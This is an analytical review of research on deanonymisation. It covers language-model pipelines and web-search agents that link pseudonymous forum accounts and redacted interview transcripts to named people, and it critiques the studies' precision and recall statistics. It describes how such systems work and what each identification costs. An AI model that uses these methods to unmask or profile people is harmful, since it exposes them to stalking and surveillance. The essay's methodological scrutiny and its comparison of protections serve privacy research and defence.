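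A forecast for a pool 1,000 times larger is of little use. For exact matching, the law's forecast was off by 29 points, while a number picked at random between zero and the last measured value was off by 35.

The paper nevertheless forecasts accuracy for the whole world. It predicts that Google's FaceNet, tested on a million faces, would correctly identify 62% of 7.53 billion people from one photo. A set of browser settings, tested on 5.5 million browsers, would identify 75% of four billion devices. A program that recognises writing style, tested on just 500 authors, would fail for nearly everyone. The direction of these forecasts is plausible, but the face forecast is for a population 7,500 times larger than the one tested, and the writing forecast is for one 15 million times larger. The forecasts also apply only to the particular programs tested, so they don't show how a better matcher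 would perform.

### Straight lines and other curves

Rocher and colleagues compared the law with three simpler curves that earlier researchers had used to extend their results. One is exponential decay, κ = *ae*^(−*bn*) + *c*, which researchers had used for phone apps and NIST for faces. Another, also used for faces, is a quadratic curve in the logarithm of the pool size, κ = *a*(log *n*)² + *b* log *n* + *c*. The third assumes that all groups are equally common, so it needs only the entropy. These are the errors, in percentage points, for pools ten times larger than the largest test.

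| Forecast | Exact | Sparse | Machine-learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Exponential decay | 15.5 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| Quadratic in log *n* | 14.6 | 9.2 | 26.2 |
| Equally common groups | 27.6 | 34.0 | 37.9 |
| Random number up to the last result | 21.4 | 21.5 | 19.1 |

The law was the most accurate for every type of matching and every distance, except for sparse matching at 1,000 times, where exponential decay had a slightly smaller error.

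The law's advantage over the quadratic curve on machine-learned matchers is less general than it appears in the table. The supplement to the paper by Rocher and colleagues breaks the errors down by type of data. On writing style, the quadratic curve was off by 39 points and the law by 11, although these forecasts started from tests with at most 50 authors. On faces, the two were nearly equal, with the quadratic curve off by 11.5 points and the law by 10.8. The law's lead was clearer on phone movements, where it was off by 2.7 points and the quadratic curve by 7.2.

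The simplest forecast is log-linear, which assumes that accuracy falls by the same number of points each time the pool grows tenfold. Researchers have since used it to forecast how well language models would identify people in large pools. Rocher and colleagues write that log-linear forecasts can be far too high or too low, but their tables don't report log-linear results separately. The errors could be larger or smaller than the quadratic curve's, because that curve's extra term lets it fit the small tests more closely but can also make its forecasts for larger pools much less accurate.

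The two invented populations show that a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. With 1,000 equal groups, correctness drops by 32 points between 100 and 1,000 people, so a log-linear forecast for 10,000 people is about 0.31, but the true value is 0.10. When half the people are one of a kind, the forecast is almost the same, about 0.30, but the true value is 0.51. In the paper's own example, a straight line would give 0.61, while the law gives 0.21.

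Tournier and de Montjoye found that a cubic curve in the logarithm of the pool size matched the decline in their phone matcher's accuracy almost perfectly up to half a million people. But a cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and can fit almost any smooth decline, so the close fit is weak evidence about the matcher's accuracy among 50 million people.

### What an average leaves out

The journal published the referees' reports with the scaling law paper. In the *Peer Review File*, Vanessa Teague, who had helped re-identify people in Australian medical data, asked why the authors had measured average risk. Adding thousands of ordinary people to a dataset lowers average correctness, but a person with very unusual details is as easy to find as before.

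The authors agreed that a low average does not make a dataset safe to release, and added an analysis of unique people. When a population has a long tail of rare groups, the number of unique people keeps growing with the population even as their share falls. In the invented population where half the people are one of a kind, correctness falls from 0.89 among 100 people to 0.51 among 10,000, while the number of people who are unique in the pool rises from about 80 to 5,000.

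Average correctness also doesn't show how useful a matcher would be if it could decline to answer. Suppose correctness is 0.5 because everyone has exactly one double. Every answer then has a 50% chance of being right, and no threshold can raise precision above that. If correctness is 0.5 because half the people are unique and the rest belong to huge groups of doubles, a matcher that answers only when exactly one person fits can identify half the population without making a mistake. The scaling law would give the same correctness in both cases, so its forecast isn't enough to predict recall at 90% precision.

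The law also does not apply when the person may be missing from the pool. The authors told the referees that they assume the target is in the dataset. Open-set tests, which allow for a missing target, are possible with the same sort of data. Tournier and de Montjoye reset their phone matcher's threshold for a match prior of 0.5 and found that only 3.3% of its most confident answers were wrong. But they measured this error rate at one pool size and did not forecast it for larger ones.

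Another referee objected that the experiments chose the attacker's knowledge at random, whereas real attackers know whatever their targets have put online. The authors replied that the law extrapolates the results of a given attack to larger populations, and that testers must still choose realistic attacks. Any bias in the small tests therefore carries over to the forecast. For example, if the test subjects had all linked their own accounts, the forecast would apply to a larger population of people who had also done so.

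The forecast also assumes that the pool grows by adding random people from the same population. This holds when the pool grows from a tenth of a city's phone users to all of them, but not when it grows from one city to the whole country. People elsewhere use different antennas, so their records rarely resemble the target's, and accuracy would fall more slowly than forecast. If the pool grows by adding the target's relatives, accuracy would fall faster than forecast.

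On their project page, Rocher and colleagues present the law as a way to expose identification systems that work in small tests but fail in use. They warn against using it to make invasive surveillance acceptable. The law could be a useful check on a system tested with 1,000 people and sold for use on 10,000. It is far less useful for deciding whether NIST's pool of 12 million faces is too small, because the best algorithms miss only about 0.1% of good mugshots there. The law's forecasts for face matchers are typically off by about 11 percentage points when the pool is ten times larger than the one tested.

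## Language models that link accounts across websites

The matchers in the earlier cases worked with data that was already easy to compare, such as names, photos, patents or lists of places visited. Forum posts are harder to compare. Someone who writes about a dog, a commute and a quarrel with a landlord gives many clues to their identity, but until recently a person had to read the posts, note the clues and look for someone who matched. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, showed that language models can do this work cheaply for thousands of accounts.

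Their system first turns each account's posts into a short description of the author. It then finds the candidates whose descriptions most resemble the query account's, and a language model reads this shortlist and picks the most likely match. The system gives its pick a confidence score and returns it only if the score is above a threshold. The system can therefore decline to answer, and it can find only people on the shortlist, both of which matter for the measurements.

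### Three sets of accounts with known owners

For the first test, the researchers looked for users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles with 995 matching Hacker News accounts, since a few people had more than one. A language model removed names, web addresses, usernames and other direct identifiers from these accounts. The system then had to find each LinkedIn user's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users, as a stalker might to find out what someone posts under a pseudonym.

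This test's strength is its pool, which contains roughly the candidates someone would face when searching for a person's Hacker News account, including look-alikes such as other programmers in the same city. Its weakness is that the people to be matched came from the roughly 1% of the pool who had linked to LinkedIn, and these users had made no attempt to hide. The researchers also kept the names of colleagues, institutions and local businesses, because none of these identifies the user directly, but someone who wanted to stay anonymous might never have mentioned them.

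For the second test, the researchers took Reddit users who had posted during 2024 in r/movies, the site's largest general film forum, and in at least one of five smaller film forums. They treated each person's posts in r/movies as one account and the posts in the smaller forums as another. The correct matches are known reliably because both halves come from a single account. The system was given only what people had said about films, and had to match 9,781 queries to 9,781 candidates. Everyone in the test had mentioned at least one film in both halves, and 48% had mentioned exactly one film in both. The pool leaves out people who post only in the smaller forums, whom a real searcher would also have to rule out.

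The third test split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later half, with a one-year gap between them. The queries were the earlier halves of 5,000 users' histories. The candidate pool held the later halves of those histories and of 5,000 others, 10,000 in all. Users needed at least three years of activity and at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. These requirements favour people who post a lot and keep the same account for years, whereas someone with a secret to discuss may open an account for one evening. A person who opens a second account to keep a subject separate is also likely to write about different things there, so two halves of one history may be easier to match than two separate accounts belonging to the same person.

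The language model refused to summarise the posts of 83 users because of inappropriate content, so the researchers dropped those users. Excluding so few users does not change the results, but people who write such posts may have more reason than most to want anonymity.

The 10,000 candidates were a small sample of Reddit. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a realistic pool would hold about a million people, even after an attacker had filtered out the obvious mismatches. A random sample of 10,000 from that million would contain only about 1% of a user's look-alikes. Goga and colleagues found the same flaw in the Twitter–Facebook studies.

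### An agent that searches the open web

The researchers also tested an agent, a language model that can run web searches and follow up on what it finds. They gave it a description of a person based on that person's posts, with direct identifiers removed, and asked it to name the person. The candidates were everyone with a presence on the web, rather than a smaller sample that would have made the task easier.

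| People | Number | Right | Wrong | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who linked to LinkedIn | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users on a careers forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |

(The first row's outcomes add up to 337, one short of the total.) The agent identified 67% of the Hacker News users, for one to four dollars each. All three groups had revealed who they were. The academics' usernames contained their real names, and the careers group had posted links to their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs. Lermen and colleagues say that the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

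Recall was much lower in the careers group, at 25%. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of these people's posts discussed software engineering in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

### Recall at 90% and 99% precision

The agent gives a single combination of precision and recall for each group. In the three controlled tests, the researchers could move the threshold and measure recall at a chosen precision. They compared their system with a classical method adapted from a 2008 attack by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. That method scores two people as similar if they share items, and gives rare items more weight than common ones.

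| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Classical method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit histories split in time | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The classical method did little better at 90% precision, with a recall of 0.1% on Hacker News and 0.4% on the split histories.

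Reading the shortlist greatly improved recall. When the system instead returned the candidate with the most similar description, recall on Hacker News was 26.3% at 90% precision and 4.4% at 99%. Ranking by similarity usually put the right person near the top, but similarity was a poor way to judge which matches were correct.

The contrast with the classical method is real, but it understates that method's ability. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the Netflix ratings it was designed for, in pools of 1,000 people. It found the right record at least 56% of the time when given two of a person's ratings with some errors added, and more than 98% of the time when given eight. That was an easier task, because the pools were small and the clues came from the person's own record.

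Lermen and colleagues had to reduce posts to data the method could use, such as 332 professional attributes for the Hacker News test. The method still ranked the right account first for 5.1% of queries, but its scores gave almost no indication of which queries it had matched correctly. In the abstract, the researchers call it the best method without a language model, but they didn't compare it with any other such method, such as a program that recognises writing style.

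In the film test, recall depended strongly on which people were tested. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Only 241 of the 9,781 users were in the second group. If the researchers had tested only that group, their reported recall would have been nearly six times as high as it was.

The results at 99% precision are less stable than those at 90%. On Hacker News, a recall of 45.1% means 445 right answers, so 99% precision allows only four wrong ones. One more confident mistake could raise the threshold and exclude many right answers. The paper gives two figures for recall at 99% precision among 89,000 candidates, 45.1% and 33.0%, and doesn't explain the difference. At 90% precision, which allows about 59 mistakes, the two figures are 54.2% and 55.2%.

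### Where the 68% comes from

The abstract reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision" but doesn't name the test. The only result in the paper that rounds to 68% is the 68.3% for Hacker News in a reduced pool of 1,000 candidates, so that is the most likely source. The split histories gave 67.3%, which rounds to 67%.

The 68% figure could still come from the test on split histories if a number changed between drafts. Lermen and colleagues also wrote an abstract for the ICLR conference, which mentions the LinkedIn and film tests but not the split histories or the 68% figure. Either way, the 68% was measured on a random sample of candidates much smaller than the site's full set of users. With all 89,000 Hacker News users in the pool, recall was about 55%.

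### From 1,000 candidates to 100 million

To measure the effect of pool size, the researchers repeated the Hacker News test with random subsets of the 89,000 candidates. They then fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of pool size and extended it to estimate recall in larger pools.

| Candidates | Recall at 90% precision, full system | Most similar description only |
|---|---|---|
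| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (forecast) | 27.4% | 0% |

The full system lost 13 points when the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates. The Twitter–Facebook matchers lost far more, falling from over 90% recall to 15% or less when tested against look-alikes. Years of posts contain far more details specific to one person than a name, a photo and a location do.

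For a pool of *N* candidates, the fitted line for the full system is

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the result by about nine points. The line passes within 3.5 points of all six measurements, but other reasonable curves also come that close, at least for the larger pools.

| Curve | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's line, fitted to all six pools | 45% | 27% |
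| A line fitted only to the four largest pools | 49% | 35% |
| A curve through 1,000 and 89,000 that loses the same proportion with each tenfold increase | 49% | 40% |

Leaving out the pools of 10 and 100 makes sense because the shortlist holds 100 candidates, so in those pools it always includes the right person. In a pool of a million, matching could often fail because the right person isn't on the shortlist. On the split Reddit histories, a shortlist of 15 candidates left out the right person about 20% of the time in a pool of 10,000. An attacker could use a longer shortlist, but would have to pay for more reading.

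All three curves could also be too high, because the decline may be getting steeper. The full system lost 5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and 8 points between 10,000 and 89,000. The version that relies only on similar descriptions lost 7 and then 14 points. With 987 queries, some of this apparent steepening could be chance.

Straight-line forecasts like this one did badly in the location and census studies. But those studies measured correctness, which requires the matcher to answer every query. When a matcher can decline to answer, its recall at 90% precision may be well above or below a straight-line forecast. If half the users are unmistakable in a pool of any size, recall can stay near 50%, far above the forecast of 27%. If every user is indistinguishable from someone else among the 100 million, recall drops to zero.

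The effect of adding candidates also depends on who they are. Hacker News doesn't have 100 million active users, so an attacker could reach that number only by adding people from elsewhere. Most of them would not be programmers and would rarely resemble a Hacker News user, so recall might fall more slowly than the line. Reddit has enough users for such a forecast to make sense. The researchers fitted a line to results from Reddit pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, and forecast a recall of about 35% at 90% precision among a million. They say readers should allow large margins of error.

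For Hacker News, a forecast for a million candidates involves about 11 times as many candidates as the largest test. When extrapolating about that far, the scaling law of Rocher and colleagues was typically off by ten percentage points for machine-learned matchers, so a true figure of 35% or 55% would not be surprising. A forecast for 100 million involves more than a thousand times as many candidates as the largest test, so the 27% figure is little better than a guess.

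### When most queries have no match

In all the controlled results so far, every query had a match in the pool. An attacker would rarely have that advantage. LinkedIn has hundreds of millions of members, so fewer than one in a thousand could own one of the 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An attacker who searched only for software engineers would find matches more often, but most searches would still have no match.

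Lermen and colleagues calculate the effect with the precision formula introduced earlier, which they write as

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

As before, π is the match prior. TPR (the true positive rate) is recall. FMR (the false match rate) is the share of findable queries that get a wrong name, and FPIR (the false positive identification rate) is the share of unfindable queries that get any name.

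The top of the fraction is the share of all queries that get a right answer, and the bottom is the share that get any answer. For example, a matcher with a TPR of 0.50, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.02 might receive 10,000 queries.

| Match prior (π) | Right answers | Wrong answers, findable queries | Wrong answers, unfindable queries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 91% |
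| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 180 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 198 | 20% |

When only one query in a hundred has a match, four out of five matches the matcher proposes are wrong, even though it correctly declines to answer 98% of the queries that have no match. To bring precision back to 90%, the attacker has to raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

TPR and FMR depend only on queries with a match, and FPIR depends only on queries without one. A tester can therefore measure all three once and use the formula to calculate precision for any match prior, as long as the matcher handles each query separately. The best version of the Reddit system doesn't, because it sets its confidence scores by comparing proposed matches for different queries. The researchers therefore applied the formula only to two simpler versions. They measured FPIR on another 5,000 Reddit users who had no match among the 10,000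 candidates.

### One match in 10,000 queries

The researchers report that even if only one query in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find at least 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision. If true, this would make mass searches practical, because an attacker could run millions of accounts through the system and expect about 90% of the names it returned to be correct.

The test was too small to support that claim. Suppose the attacker runs ten million queries and one in 10,000 has a match. That makes 1,000 people who could be found, and the system finds 9% of them, or 90. To reach 90% precision, it can return no more than ten wrong names. Nearly all of the ten million queries have no match, so the system can return a wrong name for only about one in a million of them.

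The researchers had 5,000 such queries. If the system had wrongly answered even one, the estimated FPIR would have been 1 in 5,000, which would mean about 2,000 wrong names in ten million queries and a precision of about 4%. The 9% figure is therefore possible only if the system answered none of the 5,000 at the chosen threshold. The paper derives the formula in an appendix but does not state this count.

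Seeing no errors is weak evidence that errors are extremely rare. Statisticians use the "rule of three" for such cases. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the error rate *F* at which *n* trials in a row would go without an error only 5% of the time:

(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *F* ≈ 3/*n*

For 5,000 queries, the limit is 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times the rate the claim requires. At that limit, ten million queries would produce about 6,000 wrong names along with the 90 right ones, a precision of 1.5%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the names the system gives would be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

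There is also reason to expect the worse outcome. The calculation keeps recall as high as possible by setting the threshold just above the highest score among the 5,000 unmatched queries. A new unmatched query has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring higher than all of them, because each of the 5,001 is equally likely to score highest. At that error rate, precision is about 4%.

Zero observed errors also explain why recall settled at about 9% instead of falling further as matches became rarer. When the estimated FPIR is zero, the last term in the formula is zero for every match prior, so making matches rarer no longer changes the calculated precision. Lermen and colleagues say they didn't test their best version partly because their estimates vary a lot when the match prior is small, but this problem applies equally to the versions they tested.

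The data do support a smaller claim, that with an FPIR of 6 in 10,000 and a recall of 9%, precision stays at 90% as long as at least one query in 18 has a match and wrong answers to findable queries are negligible. Extending the claim to cases where only one query in 10,000 has a match would take about three million unmatched queries without an error. Nobody would have to label them, since any answer to them is wrong, but running a language model on that many accounts is expensive. Even then, the result would hold only for a pool of 10,000, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a look-alike for an unmatched query.

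### Does the precision carry over to real users?

Lermen and colleagues argue that the system may have lower recall on ordinary users but should not make wrong guesses at a higher rate, because it should decline to answer when an account contains few clues.

The agent's results partly support this. Users in the careers group revealed less than the Hacker News users, and the agent identified far fewer of them. But it also guessed wrongly less often, for 3% of people compared with 7%, so precision stayed at 90%. The academics are a counterexample, because the agent guessed wrongly for 20% of them and its precision was 72%. Both Reddit groups are so small that one or two people could substantially change the results, but the system's rate of wrong guesses doesn't seem to be fixed.

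Precision falls when people are harder to find, even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same. On Hacker News, at the threshold for 90% precision, the system named the right account for 54% of people and a wrong one for about 6%. If it found ordinary users only a tenth as often and still named a wrong account for 6%, fewer than half of its answers would be right. A stricter threshold makes this drop smaller. At 99% precision, the system named a wrong account for only about 0.5% of people, and the same tenfold fall in recall would leave precision at about 91%. Lermen and colleagues are therefore right to concentrate on very low error rates, although the 0.5% figure is based on only about four mistakes.

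A commenter on Lermen and colleagues' summary of their paper points out that none of the users in these tests were actively trying to stay anonymous. Someone who is trying may give a false age, city or job when they post. These false clues may lead the system to confidently pick the wrong person, whereas missing clues would give it a reason to decline to make a match.

The models may also have been trained on some of these accounts, since the researchers suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit. They note that letting a model reason for longer improved the results, which suggests that it wasn't relying on memory alone. But *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that newer models recognise prolific posters, and that one can name the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. If recognition contributed to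 the earlier results, those results would apply less well to people who post rarely.

Volunteers can confirm results that researchers cannot check against public information. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write dossiers on consenting volunteers from online sources, and the volunteers rated the dossiers as highly accurate. In a related test, agents answered intrusive questions about volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. But the agents knew whom they were investigating, so the study doesn't measure how often a system attaches the wrong name to an anonymous account. A similar study could measure that if volunteers privately disclosed their pseudonymous accounts to the researchers, although people with the most to hide would probably not take part.

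## Interview transcripts searched against the open web

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. An AI program asked the questions. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Two studies have since used AI agents to try to identify the scientists by searching the web.

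The candidate pool is the whole web, as it was when an agent searched for Hacker News and Reddit users, so the result isn't inflated by a small pool. Unlike those users, the interviewees were not chosen for having revealed who they were. But the researchers had no list of the interviewees' names, so they couldn't check the agents' answers.

### Two searches for the same scientists

The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out the interviews that discussed published work, which left 24 of the 125. An agent then searched for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. Li repeated the search until no new candidate received the top rating. Each transcript took about four minutes and cost less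 than 50 cents.

Seven transcripts got a match with the top rating. Li compared the transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the matches, in which details such as the methods, timeline and team make-up agreed. The seventh scientist was probably describing a paper still under review, and the agent had found other work by many of the same people.

Li matched six interviews to publications, but only some of those matches identify a person. When the match is a thesis, the interviewee must be its only author, but a match to a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people.

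Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the interview transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent gave a name for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names right. They judged two wrong because the transcript contradicted the named academic's profile. For the other 22 scientists, the agent refused the task or gave no name.

### Nine of 33 or nine of 125

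With so few people, chance alone could change these rates a lot. For a share *p* of *n* people, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works for small samples, gives the 95% range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96.

| Study | People counted | Identified | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% | 12% to 45% |
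| Li | All 125 scientists | 6 | 4.8% | 2.2% to 10% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 who described past research | 9 | 27% | 15% to 44% |
| Lermen and colleagues | All 125 scientists | 9 | 7.2% | 3.8% to 13% |

The intervals account for chance variation in which scientists took part, but not for matches that the researchers misjudged. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's, but it also searched for more people, and the two success rates are nearly the same.

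The match rate changes almost fourfold depending on the denominator. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reported at least 9 out of 33 (27%), while Lermen and colleagues give 9 out of 125 (7.2%) in their own online summary. Both figures are correct. The 27% is more relevant to a scientist about to describe a finished project to an interviewer, while the 7.2% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to publish all 125 transcripts. The 7.2% is a minimum, provided the nine matches are right, because the agent never searched for the other 92 scientists.

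Both studies had good reason to concentrate on people who described past research, because a publication gives the agent something distinctive to find and a human judge something to compare with the transcript. Publications also make these scientists easier to identify than most people. Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that Li chose scientists almost arbitrarily, because she is a scientist herself, but the choice probably raised the success rate considerably.

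None of the four shares measures recall, because nobody knows how many of the scientists could be found. Ko and colleagues had the same problem with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They picked 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and their agent produced ten names that they could corroborate from public evidence. They report the count but no rate, which is sensible because 25% would describe only histories picked for being revealing.

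### Judging a match without an answer key

A human judge sees much the same evidence as the agent, so a look-alike who fits the transcript well enough to mislead the agent may mislead the judge too. Precision in the second study was 9 out of 11, or 82%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 95%. If one of those nine matches were also wrong, precision would fall to 73%.

The 22 unanswered cases are also hard to interpret, because Lermen and colleagues report refusals on privacy grounds together with cases where the agent found too little evidence to answer. The agent's success rate among the people it tried to identify could be anywhere from 27% (nine of 33), if none of the 22 were refusals, to 82% (nine of 11), if all of them were.

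Readers also can't work out recall at 90% precision, because Lermen and colleagues again report a single result for the agent instead of a curve.

Researchers can't hold the search constant. Lermen and colleagues point out that commercial search is opaque, so they can't separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's. The web also changes, and Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as the papers they described are published.

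Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran an agent on all 1,250 transcripts to measure how unstable the answers are. On the first pass, it gave a confident answer for 124. Of these answers, 61 named a person, 60 identified Anthropic's dataset instead, and three identified a business. A second attempt at the 60 transcripts that had led to the dataset produced 11 more names.

The researchers then searched for these 72 people up to four times each. They kept a match if the same name came up in at least three runs, including two with high confidence. Only 42 of the 72 passed. A separate search procedure added one more, making 43, or 3.4% of the transcripts. Different runs tended to produce different names when the interviewee had a common kind of career, such as freelance 3D character artist.

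Repetition removes answers that change between runs, but an agent can make the same mistake four times. The count also depends on what qualifies as a match. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026), from the same laboratory, found 53 identifiable people or small groups, such as a paper's authors, in the same 1,250 transcripts. They acknowledge that their list is only a proxy for the truth unless the participants confirm it.

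### 822 simulated interviews with known subjects

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to build realistic simulated data for this kind of test. Wen and Li published an attempt in October, and the general press covered it in November in reports such as Libnanews' *IA et anonymat* (2026).

The test used 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work, and had linked to a web page about themselves. A language model extracted facts about each person from the linked pages. Another model used those facts to write an invented interview about AI at work that only hinted at names and employers. Two models and human reviewers then looked for remaining identifiers. AI agents had to name the person behind each interview. They could run up to ten web searches but could not see results from r/IAmA.

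Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning level and search access. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. An interview counted as solved if any of the agent's suggestions was right, and some agents made several. One made 2,087 suggestions for the 822 interviews.

The answer key makes it possible to test whether an agent's confidence ratings match its accuracy, which could not be done with seven matches checked by hand. For the six strongest set-ups with search, between 18% and 45% of all suggestions were correct, but among those marked as high or very high confidence, the range was 89% to 97%. The labels were less reliable for other models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro marked a name "high", it was right 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "very high".

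Even with a key, the scoring is slightly generous. To allow for misspellings, Wen and Li accept any name that scores at least 0.80 on a standard measure of string similarity. "John Stone" scores 0.88 against "John Smith", so a wrong person with a similar name could count as correct, though this should be rare.

### What the simulation makes easier

The simulated interviews contain facts from web pages that the agent may be able to find. Real interviewees also talk about unpublished work, misremember dates and leave things out. Wen and Li say they put realism ahead of including every fact, but they told the model to include "as many provided attributes as possible". About half of each person's facts appeared in the interview.

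To check realism, 30 people tried to tell 50 real interviews from 50 simulated ones. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated interviews sound real, but it doesn't show that real people reveal as much about themselves as the simulated interviewees do.

The agents searched the real web, so the simulation didn't remove other candidates. But its subjects were not an ordinary population, and there are probably few other people who fit the same description as each of them. Journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors make up 57% of the 822 subjects. Some subjects were so well known that models could name them from memory: three of the models identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects without web search.

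Results also varied greatly by occupation. When only confident answers were counted, the average set-up identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. The best identified 61 of the 74 professors, or 82%, far above the 25% and 27% for real scientists. Newer models explain some of that difference, and easier interviews probably explain some of it too. Running one model on both sets would help separate the two causes.

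Every subject also had a public web page, so this was another closed-set test. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

### Protecting the transcripts

A simulation is better for comparing protections because the subjects and the answer key stay the same while the text changes. Wen and Li tested six protections on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the set-ups.

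| Protection | Average accuracy | Best set-up | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% | 0% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 62% | 85% | 0.4% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 46% | 66% | 1.5% |
| Paraphrase passages picked by a trained model | 48% | 73% | 0.9% |
| Delete those passages | 35% | 56% | 2.6% |
| Replace facts with false ones | 34% | 57% | 0.9% |
| Tell the agent to protect privacy | 22% | 58% | 0% |

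Wen and Li drew the 143 interviews only from those that at least one set-up had solved. As a result, Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, scores 97% on unprotected text in this table but less than half that on all 822 interviews.

An attacker can choose the best model, so the average makes the protections look stronger than they are. Even the column for the best set-up understates the risk, because different models identify different people. With false facts, the best set-up found 57% of the subjects, but the 12 together found 69%. For masking, the paper reports that at least one attacker succeeded on 85.3% of interviews, but Kimi K3 alone scored 85.3%, so the true combined figure is probably higher.

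Instructing the agent to protect privacy gave the lowest average, but some models largely did not follow the instruction, and an attacker would leave it out. When agents withheld a name, it had already appeared in their search results 37% of the time.

Tests on real transcripts also suggest that masking gives weak protection. Li and colleagues applied the same masking tool to the 53 transcripts they had judged identifiable, and three models still matched 26, 27 and 40 of them. Their own method, which finds revealing details and rewrites them, reduced the matches to between zero and seven. The rewritten transcripts kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher might want, compared with 96% after masking.

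### Asking the participants

When participants consent to being identified, researchers can search the real web and still know the correct answers. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) simulated three weeks of location data around the real home and work addresses of consenting participants. The researchers also searched for each participant by hand to establish how identifiable that person was, and compared the agent's results with their own. This manual search provides a count of the people who could be found, which the interview studies lack.

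In the dossier study by Paleka and colleagues, an agent worked out a volunteer's home address from an email domain. The volunteer confirmed the address and believed it wasn't recorded anywhere online.

The same approach could work for the Anthropic interviews. Li sent the company a few matches to verify, but the paper reports no confirmation. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". If the company can still contact the scientists, it could ask them privately whether the matches were right. It could also ask the scientists the agents didn't find whether the work they had described was public. The answers would give a better denominator than either 33 or 125.

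## Naming the author of a text without a list of candidates

The newest language models can sometimes name an author from memory, whereas the agents that traced interviews to scientists had to search the web. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models a single unsigned text and asked who wrote it. The best model named the right person for more than half of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public.

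A test like this can't have too few candidates, because the researchers don't supply any. Its results still depend heavily on whose texts they choose.

### Writing style among 100,000 blogs

Identifying authors by their writing style is called stylometry. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used it to work out who wrote the disputed Federalist papers, political essays with only a few possible authors. Half a century later, researchers could still distinguish among only about 300 candidates.

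In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) raised the number of possible authors to 100,000 bloggers. Their program learned each blogger's style from posts whose author was known, then looked for the blogger whose style best matched a set of anonymous posts. It picked the right author more than 20% of the time, and the right author was among its top 20 guesses about 35% of the time. With only one anonymous post, it picked the right author about 7.5% of the time.

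The program's precision rose from 20% to over 80% when it answered only if it was confident, but its recall halved to about 10%, according to Narayanan's blog post about the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). Narayanan also writes that accuracy "drops off gently" as the number of authors grows, and predicts that the method will work on even larger pools.

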